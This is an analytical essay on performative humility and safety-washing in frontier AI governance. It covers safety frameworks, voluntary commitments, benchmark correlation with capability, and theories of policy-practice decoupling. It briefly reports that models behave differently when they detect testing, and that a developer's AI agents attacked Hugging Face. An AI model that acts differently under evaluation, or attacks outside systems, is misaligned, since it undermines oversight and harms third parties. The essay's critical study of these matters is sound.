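# Performative humility and safety-washing in AI governance

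## Who decides how advanced AI is built, and what outsiders can see

Critics accuse the institutions that build or govern advanced artificial intelligence of performative humility and safety-washing. An institution shows performative humility when it says it may be wrong but makes its decisions no more open to correction. It safety-washes when it presents itself, a product or a practice as safer, or more committed to safety, than it is. Both charges concern a gap between what an institution shows the public and how it makes decisions, and a handful of companies make most decisions about advanced AI internally.

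Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, writing software or operating a computer. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. Few organisations can afford this, and hardly any could afford it just to check another company's claims.

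### The decisions and the people who take them

A frontier developer must decide at least three things about a model: whether to train it and under what containment, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it to anyone else. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows the same order, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal use is easy to overlook because it involves no public launch. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a model can matter a good deal before the public has heard of it.

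A developer can release a model to everyone, to paying customers through a controlled online service, or only to a short list of partners. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had chosen to limit its model Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, and had just decided to add another 150 organisations.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether to deploy a model. Staff prepare one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the result. The group's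 role is therefore only advisory, and its members are themselves company leaders.

Other developers' decision-making is often harder to follow. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the published safety policies of twelve companies and found it unclear who has the final say or a veto on serious matters such as pausing development.

### Who can restrain them

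The board of directors is the check closest to management and can in principle overrule it. But OpenAI describes its board committee's role as "oversight", which can mean anything from a veto to a quarterly briefing. Staff can object internally, resign, or report what they know to the authorities. Because so much of the work happens out of public view, some governance schemes now protect whistleblowers, employees who disclose a danger without the company's permission.

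Companies also recruit outside advisers. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). Such a council brings in knowledge that the company may lack, but whether it can restrain anything depends on what the company does with its advice.

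Outside evaluators check the developer's claims against evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for these evaluations, which the Russian technology outlet iXBT summarised in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). Independent organisations would assess the company's safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use), test its main safeguards under realistic conditions, audit its tests for dangerous capabilities, and investigate serious incidents. The scope would be agreed beforehand, and access would take account of the company's intellectual property. OpenAI was still discussing pilot projects with several organisations at the time, so the principles are so far mainly evidence of what the company was prepared to offer.

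Governments differ in how much they can require of AI companies. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and California has a narrower one, but the US federal government has mostly asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (listed in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. Federal bodies can also use older powers against AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary from October, describes the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, state attorneys general and congressional committees as increasingly aggressive in investigating alleged harms.

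Courts are the last to get involved, usually after something has gone wrong. People harmed by an AI system can sue for compensation under existing law, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that this law is well suited to such cases. A plaintiff may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that deployed it and the user. Lawsuits can also discourage companies from slowing development. Crowell & Moring mention that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits against AI companies for allegedly coordinating to do so.

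Many people might object to a release, but most of them have no way to do so in time. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. The federal scheme of June 2026 is a step towards one, but it is voluntary.

### How a test result is meant to trigger a safeguard

Developers say that they bind themselves in the meantime, and the field's vocabulary mostly describes how they do it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including things nobody wants it to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A threshold is a level of capability, which the developer describes in advance, at which a model calls for different treatment. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. A safety framework is a company's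 published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models, and if-then commitments usually form its core. A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model, with pre-release test results, some account of how the company trained the model, and its known limitations.

OpenAI's model Astra is an example of this mechanism. The company's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for cybersecurity and other risks. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model still in development reaches Critical, the company also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could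 find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which required stronger safeguards under the framework.

This is how an if-then commitment should operate, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged that the model had met it, and decided which safeguards would be sufficient. It could also change the rule. Two weeks before the announcement, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level. (The breach was an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026.) A careful company may well rewrite its framework after such an episode, but the developer still controls the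 rules throughout.

Evaluations can miss dangerous capabilities. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and some behave differently when they can tell. A team that finds no dangers may also have had too little time or access. Developers know this, and in 2025 several of them applied heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold, though they had not shown that it had. This is some evidence that professed uncertainty can change a decision.

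### The main instruments since 2023

Most public rules for frontier developers began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Five instruments come up in nearly every dispute about whether the companies mean what they say.

- July 2023: the White House commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recount.
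- May 2024: the Seoul commitments. At an international summit in South Korea, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models.
- 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies may sign it or not, but the AI Act behind it is law, and signing gives them a way to show that they comply. More than two dozen had signed by December 2025.
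- 2025: California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them.
- 29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed it, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. It is a voluntary pledge of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

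Although the latest item in this sequence is another promise rather than a law, safety frameworks have become less voluntary. Companies offered them voluntarily in 2023 and pledged them in Seoul. California now requires them, and the EU's AI Office expects them from signatories with the most advanced models. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both regimes, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. Lawmakers now rely on documents that companies write about themselves, which makes it more important to know how closely those documents match what the companies do internally.

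### What outsiders cannot see

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but outsiders know only the part of this that the developer publishes. Bengio and colleagues count such "information asymmetries" among the main obstacles to governing AI, and add that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their own frameworks. The frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standard external audit exists.

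Some of the secrecy has good reasons. A company may want to protect its intellectual property, or may fear that describing its defences would help an attacker. Silence therefore proves little about whether a company has kept its commitments. This limited what Wang and colleagues could learn when they checked the White House commitments. They relied on companies' disclosures and gave no credit for an item when they couldn't find sufficient public evidence for it, so a company that had quietly kept its promise would have received no more credit than one that had ignored it. Disclosure also has limits as evidence, because a company can truthfully document a practice that it would have followed without any pledge. Wang and colleagues therefore want signatories to report in a way that makes clear whether they changed anything. Otherwise, they warn, a public commitment can give the illusion of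 significant action where a company has changed nothing.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments became weaker or vaguer in successive versions of their frameworks. They also found that when a company publishes neither a log of its changes nor its reasons for them, outside readers can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

Deliberation is harder to observe than any of this. Imagine two companies, each with a panel that reviews every new model and leaders who are free to reject its advice. Each company releases ten models in a row with its panel's approval. In the first, the panel sent two of the models back for more testing, and the leaders would have shelved any model it opposed. In the second, the panel members learned early on which answer the leaders wanted, and gave it. Both companies publish a framework, a system card for each model and a sentence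 about expert review, and both add that they may be wrong and are still learning. All of these statements could be true at both companies. The companies differ in what would have happened if the panel had objected, but outsiders see only the ten approvals.

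## What performative humility and safety-washing mean

A company shows performative humility when its panel has learned to tell leaders what they want to hear, because such a panel doesn't make the company's decisions any more open to correction. If the company also cites the panel as proof that it takes safety seriously, it is safety-washing as well.

An institution is "open to correction" if it would decide differently when shown that it was wrong. The charge of performative humility has force only when an institution's display of humility suggests an openness that its decisions lack. Read literally, the definition also covers an institution that has always listened to its critics and has just started saying so, since saying so doesn't make it more open. Nobody has reason to complain about that, because what the institution says is accurate.

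"Performative" here has its everyday critical meaning of "for show". Philosophers of language use the word in a nearly opposite sense, for utterances that carry out the act they name, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Saying "we welcome correction" does not by itself correct anything.

A developer can safety-wash by boasting, for example by calling a model its safest yet because of a test that has little to do with safety. Performative humility can concern subjects other than safety. A ministry might invite comments on its plan to subsidise data centres after it has signed the contracts. The two overlap when an institution presents its doubts as evidence that it is careful. This is easy for a frontier developer to do, since people would expect a careful company to admit that its product may be dangerous.

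### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a product or company look better for the environment than it is. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. It is an awkward first example because reusing towels does save water, but Westerveld's complaint was that the hotels mainly wanted to save on laundry.

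By 2018 critics were applying the idea to technology. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, traces the term "ethics-washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner thought policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate had chosen ethics as the easier option. He describes a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company acted, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

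The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave the term "ethics washing" a sharper meaning in April 2019, after nine months on an expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Times Higher Education reported that he described it as an attempt to "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay" or avoid regulation. He and a colleague had drawn up a list of uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as scoring citizens. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that industry members then succeeded in getting the phrase "red lines" removed from the text. Yet Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. The two judgements are compatible because, on his definition, even a good document can be part of ethics washing if companies use it to put off a binding one.

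Later that year, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group, made a broader accusation in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Large technology companies were willing to accept voluntary principles, or mild rules requiring technical adjustments, but they opposed laws that would curb or ban a technology. Ochigame argued that the academic work they funded on "ethical AI" supported this position. For example, while several American cities banned facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied for laws that would require tests for bias rather than a ban.

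Frontier developers now talk mostly about safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) searched 424 articles that OpenAI had put on its website up to July 2025. Only 16 contained any form of the word "ethics", while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Word counts can't show whether a company means what it says, but they help explain why its critics needed a new term. By 2022, contributors to online forums about AI risk were using "safety-washing" to mean misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company. One method they listed was to start a safety team, feature it in the press and give it little power.

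### Capability gains presented as safety gains

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the word more narrowly, to mean misrepresenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety. They studied benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks researchers use to compare models. Suppose a developer trains a larger model and it scores higher on a test of truthfulness. The developer can announce a safety gain, but if the score depends mostly on how many facts a model knows, almost any larger model would have scored higher.

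To find out how often this could happen, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of several dozen language models on capability benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, common-sense reasoning and other fields. They reduced each model's results to one capabilities score. (This is the model's position along the first principal component, the direction in which the models' scores differ most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among chat models.) They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

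| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
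| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent.

Two measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, show how the confusion arises. Let *c* be the confidence a model states and *p* the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Calibration error depends only on the gap between *p* and *c*. The Brier score averages (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and lower is better. A model that claims 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that claims 85 per cent and is right 95 per cent of the time is less well calibrated, yet it gets a much better Brier score of 0.0575 because its higher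 accuracy makes *p*(1 − *p*) smaller. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent among chat models, and calibration error at only 20.1 per cent.

A high correlation shows only that a developer could use a benchmark to safety-wash. The larger model may really be more truthful, and its users may be better off. Ren and colleagues object that such a gain would have come anyway, and that other dangers grew with it, as the biosecurity result suggests.

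The models in that study are now old, and later work complicates its findings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for known risks and 79 per cent relied mainly on a pass rate, which ignores how bad a failure would be.

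The scoring method can also affect what a safety test measures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. The ranking of models correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test when they were scored on accuracy across unsafe and harmless records, but at only 0.16 when they were scored solely on how often they recognised harmless ones. A developer that quotes a safety score may therefore be reporting capability or something else, without knowing which.

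### Owning a limitation

The opposite of performative humility is real humility. *Intellectual Humility* (2017), by Dennis Whitcomb, Heather Battaly, Jason Baehr and Daniel Howard-Snyder, defines it as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Owning a limitation takes more than admitting it. A woman who owns her bad memory believes she has one, says so when it matters, cares enough to carry a notebook, and feels some regret when she forgets a friend's birthday. An arrogant person doesn't own her limitations enough, while a servile one is so preoccupied with hers that she may defer to people who know less than she does.

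An institution can't feel regret, so it seems better to judge whether it owns its limitations by how it handles errors than by how modest its members are. Somebody must have the job of finding errors, the findings must reach the decision-maker in time, and the decision-maker must be able and willing to act on them. Members leave, and even modest people can follow a procedure in which no objection ever reaches the person who signs off. Saying "we have limitations" is only one part of owning them, and it is the part that takes the least effort and is easiest to see from outside.

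In the first volume of *The Nature and Destiny of Man* (1941), the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argues that even recognising oneself as a sinner before God can become an expression of spiritual pride. This happens when Christians think they are more righteous than others because they are more contrite.

Niebuhr was writing about individuals, but a company could do something similar by claiming a special right to build a dangerous technology because it worries about the danger more than its rivals do. The worry may be sincere, and the company may even be the best one to build it. Still, one would expect a confession of fallibility to be a reason for accepting more checks, and this company uses it as a reason for others to trust it with more power. A longer or more moving confession wouldn't help, since the company could use it the same way.

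### Whether washing requires intent

Metzinger defines ethics washing as something done "in order to" achieve a purpose. Ochigame thought the lobbying had worked regardless of what the individuals involved intended, and some of them apparently meant well. Ochigame recalls a private meeting between Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind and the first co-chair of the Partnership on AI, which five technology companies had set up. The two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", and said they had started with nobler aims. Ito attributed the change to "the trajectory that these things take". This is one participant's account, and neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

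Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, distinguish pretext, washing and framing. Whether an argument is a pretext can depend on motive, because a pretext hides the real reason for doing something. Whether a claim is washing can depend on its content, specifically whether it exaggerates or conceals what a practice does. Framing means selecting some facts over others to favour an interpretation, and the selected facts may all be true.

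If a developer truthfully announces that outside experts tested its model before release but leaves out that they had only two days, it is framing. If readers reasonably conclude from the announcement that the testing was thorough, it is also washing. If the experts instead had six months and did superb work, but the company hired them only so that it could tell legislators no law was needed, the testing would be a pretext but not washing. In these terms, Metzinger's charge of ethics washing is largely a charge of pretext.

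Neither performative humility nor safety-washing, as defined above, requires intent. If they did, outsiders would have to establish a state of mind, and a company of thousands may not have a single one. A misleading claim also does the same damage whether or not it is deliberate. Still, "washing" sounds deliberate, and it seems harsh to use the same word for a researcher who publishes a misleading truthfulness score in good faith and a company that buries a bad result. Ren and colleagues say that people can exploit confusion about what counts as safety "intentionally or not", and of the three sources of safetywashing they describe, only corporate public relations is plainly about looking good to the public. In the other two, work by well-known safety researchers tends to get the safety label by default, and other researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

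Intent matters for assigning blame and for predicting what a company will do next. A company that misled people by accident should correct itself once somebody points out the error. Carrying on suggests that it has at best stopped caring, though this inference needs caution. Ren and colleagues complained in 2024 that Google DeepMind and others were presenting results on one part of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in commercial releases. The companies may be indifferent, or each may report the number because the others do.

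### Lies, incompetence and well-calibrated doubt

Some safety-washing consists of lies, such as an invented test result, but a company can also safety-wash with true statements, or with false ones that it believes. Performative humility seldom involves a lie and is hard to challenge, because "we may be wrong" is true of everyone.

Incompetence concerns the quality of decisions. A regulator whose staff can't interpret test results may miss a dangerous model, and if it assures the public that the risks are under control, it is safety-washing without knowing it. A highly competent organization can still practice performative humility. A company may decide well nine times out of ten and refuse correction when it gets the tenth decision wrong.

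Well-calibrated doubt is harder to distinguish from a display of doubt, because both can leave a decision unchanged. Suppose a developer estimates a 5 per cent chance that a safeguard will fail, releases the model and says that it may be wrong. The doubt did not stop the release, but it is still part of how the developer decides if an estimate of 20 per cent would have led it to hold the model back. If new tests raise the estimate to 25 per cent and the developer goes ahead with no new reason to release the model, the doubt was for show.

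### Testing the definitions on invented cases

Suppose a standards council ends every report by warmly inviting criticism, receives 200 comments in five years, and changes nothing. This is probably performative humility, but these facts aren't enough to meet the definition, because an open-minded council would also have changed nothing if all 200 comments were mistaken. To show that the humility was performative, one would need to find a correct comment that the council didn't act on.

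Suppose the head of a laboratory ridicules critics and has never admitted a mistake. When an outside tester shows that a safeguard fails, the laboratory withdraws the model within two days and calls this scheduled maintenance. On the philosophers' account, the laboratory isn't humble, and the label is safety-washing because it hides that the model was unsafe. But the laboratory is a responsive institution, because it changed its decision when evidence showed the decision was wrong. The ridicule could still do harm later if people who expect it don't report the next flaw.

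A company can be safety-washing even if its safety team is sincere. For example, the team might publish good research and appear in the company's recruitment films while managers set release dates without consulting it. This is safety-washing because the company shows off a team whose findings don't affect its decisions. Sociologists call this gap between declared policy and practice decoupling. The team may also be part of the intended audience. Robin Berjon, who writes about ethics in technology, lists reassuring a company's own employees among the uses of ethics washing.

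Suppose forty scientists sign an open letter asking an agency to ban a model. The agency refuses, publishes its reasons, and names the test result that would change its mind. Someone runs the test, and the agency turns out to be right. The agency was open to correction throughout, but judging it by the number of concessions it made would understate its openness.

Another company gives in to every critic, whether or not the critic is right. It loosens a filter when users complain, tightens it when a newspaper complains, and loosens it again a month later. This resembles what philosophers call servility, and it isn't openness to correction.

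R-Judge has a similar weakness. Wang, Han and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "unsafe" would earn 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, a higher score than five of the 21 models they tested. On a measure that weights unsafe and harmless records equally, it would get 0.5, no better than guessing. Judging an institution likewise requires looking at how it treats both wrong and right criticism.

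### When the accusation becomes a pose

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies were using the language of ethics to support deregulation and self-regulation. She also warned about "ethics bashing", a reaction in which critics equated ethics with things like ethics boards and self-governance schemes, and so trivialised moral philosophy as well.

Accusations of safety-washing can go wrong in a related way, when critics treat opposite actions as evidence of bad faith. They may say that a company is hiding something if it publishes no safety framework, but dismiss a published framework as public relations. They may call a company reckless for releasing a model, but accuse it of advertising the model's power if it holds the model back. These critics have the fault they object to, since no evidence would change what they say.

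It is easier to mislead people about AI safety than about the environment. On one of the early forum posts about safety-washing, a commenter pointed out that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter feared that people would use the term to attack those who favoured a different approach. For instance, some researchers regard work on biased outputs as a distraction from catastrophic risks, while others regard it as safety work in its own right. This is a good objection to loose accusations, but a weaker one when a company has said exactly what it will do and hasn't done it.

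The charge is refutable only if the accuser names the display and the decision it concerns, explains what a responsive institution would have done differently, and states what evidence would lead them to withdraw the charge. This is fairly easy in the narrow case of benchmarks. A developer can publish the benchmark's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, or train the same model with and without a safety technique and show that the safety score rises while capability stays level.

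Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for institutions, including early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake, independent outside oversight, openness about the reasons for each decision, and a clear statement of what happens when the institution's ethical commitments conflict with the law. An outsider can check most of these, but a company could satisfy several with a panel it ignores. Openness about reasons comes closest to what an accuser needs. A company whose panel had sent two models back for more testing could answer the charge by publishing the panel's objections and what it did about them.

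## How declared policy comes apart from practice

A company can end up with a panel it ignores even if nobody there set out to mislead the public. Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered an influential explanation of how this happens in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They wanted to know why organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that staff work around them. The usual answer was that formal structure coordinates complicated work. They thought organisations also adopt structures because people expect a proper organisation to have them. They called these expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whether or not the structures work. For example, all sorts of firms set up personnel departments once psychologists had a theory of personnel selection and a profession based on it.

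A firm that meets such expectations gains legitimacy, and with it money, support and some protection from blame. Using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", as Meyer and Rowan put it, whether or not the technique does any good.

An organisation's formal structure can conflict with its work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different audiences contradict one another. The organisation could refuse to follow the rules, but it would lose support. Admitting that its structure doesn't suit its work would have much the same result, and promising reform would concede that the present arrangements are inadequate. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations instead keep the structure, let people get on with the work, and avoid looking closely at whether the two match. In this process, called decoupling, managers delegate to professionals,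 leave goals vague and play down data on results. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients."

Decoupled organisations keep running because people assume that their colleagues are competent and honest. Inspection casts doubt on that assumption, so insiders dislike it and outsiders often avoid it too. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since people who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. At a frontier developer, however, this confidence could leave a risk unexamined without anyone lying. The engineers might assume that the safety panel has examined the risk, while the panel assumes that the engineers would have mentioned anything serious. The press office could still truthfully report that the company has both engineers and a panel.

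Meyer and Rowan expected policy and practice to diverge more in organizations whose output is hard to inspect. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker depends at least partly on making good ones. A school's output is much harder to inspect. AI safety seems closer to the school, because a year without a disaster doesn't show whether the safeguards prevented one.

Their paper is theoretical, but later fieldwork supports the claim that decoupling can happen without a plan. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When the response arose locally, without coordination across the firm, it was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone intending it.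 A gap between policy and practice is therefore weak evidence about anyone's motives.

### How courts come to accept the symbols

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt structures that signal obedience to a law, whether or not those structures change the behaviour the law is about. Her main case was American employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned it but left employers a lot of room to decide what compliance meant, and many responded with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies.

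*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how these structures then influenced the law. People within organisations came to see them as signs of compliance, and judges later did too. Edelman and her co-authors call this "legal endogeneity" because the organisations that a law is supposed to govern help decide what counts as obeying it.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examines the consequences in a representative sample of federal judicial opinions from the 35 years after the Act. Some judges took a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it worked, and employers were much more likely to win those cases. This is a correlation, and a judge who already believed the employer may have mentioned the procedure as an extra reason. Still, an employer's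 lawyer who reads such opinions will advise having a procedure, and the opinions give little reason to spend money on making it work.

Regulators are also tempted to rely on documents, because a small agency can check that a document exists far more easily than it can check what people do. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could likewise come to treat having the safety framework that California requires as nearly sufficient proof. Edelman's findings don't show that this will happen, but they suggest watching for it in the first cases.

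### When talk replaces action

In Meyer and Rowan's account, policy and practice diverge. The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further, arguing that talk can replace action, which he called organised hypocrisy. An organisation facing conflicting demands gives one audience talk and another action. *Timely Hypocrisy* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) quotes his central claim: "Talk and decisions in one direction compensate for actions in the opposite direction". One of his examples is a council for gender equality. Once it exists, everyone feels that somebody is dealing with the issue, so action can be postponed.

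Organised hypocrisy doesn't require anyone to be insincere. A developer's policy staff may sincerely tell legislators that safety comes first while its sales staff sincerely promise customers the new model by spring. Meyer and Rowan's account suggests that a panel set up for show may make no difference to a company's decisions, but Brunsson's predicts that it will make them worse, because the people who would have pressed for action stop worrying.

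### Two gaps

By 2012 outsiders were demanding more accountability and transparency, which made it harder for organisations to adopt a policy without carrying it out. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argued that researchers had concentrated on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked the gap between means and ends, which had become more common and more consequential. In such cases, an organisation does what it said it would do, but this doesn't produce the result it claims to seek.

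In an invented AI example of the first gap, a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it. Engineers start fixing their code with an early version because it is better than the old model, and the testers receive the finished version three weeks later. Everyone involved thinks that "use" begins with the official rollout, so nobody notices a breach. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argues that companies miss such problems because the routines that make them efficient can filter out the risk information that regulators want them to find.

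The same essay gives a real example of the second gap. Developers train models to refuse certain content and test whether the models do so. This reduces a hazard, or possibility of harm, but may not reduce the harm people suffer. Safety training becomes less effective in the very long conversations some users have with chatbots, and there have been reports of damage to users' mental and physical health. A developer could run every test it promised and still have this problem. The reports show that a test of single answers can miss what happens over hundreds of them, though they don't show how common such harm is or that the training did nothing to reduce it.

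An auditor who confirms that a company followed its framework can close the gap between policy and practice but leave the gap between means and ends open. Bromley and Powell also expected organisations with a means–ends gap to make their internal structures more complex, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals. Outsiders can easily mistake constant reform for responsiveness.

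### The Responsible Care programme

Researchers can compare what American chemical companies declare with what they achieve because the companies have to report their toxic emissions plant by plant. The industry's reputation collapsed in the 1980s, especially after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a program to improve members' environmental and safety performance and thereby the public's opinion of them.

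Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to set up these practices but didn't specify how far to cut pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to verify them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never used its power to expel a firm.

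King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. For each plant, King and Lenox added up the emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. They then scored the plant by how far this total was above or below their estimate of what a plant of its size and industry would normally emit that year. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

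Firms that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster. In the main regressions, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox were cautious about this result because it lost statistical significance in a model that controls for lasting differences between firms. That model estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. The study measured only emissions, so members may have done better on accidents or worker safety.

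The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly among firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to firms that hadn't joined.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on this and later studies of the programme to explain why such schemes fail. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members may make less effort once they have the badge (moral hazard), and any firm may benefit from the industry's better reputation without working for it (free riding).

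The industry did change the programme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported the industry's reply to the research, which was that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The industry's spokesman also said that the World Summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. This repeats Edelman's pattern, since an official body's recognition of a programme doesn't show what its members emit.

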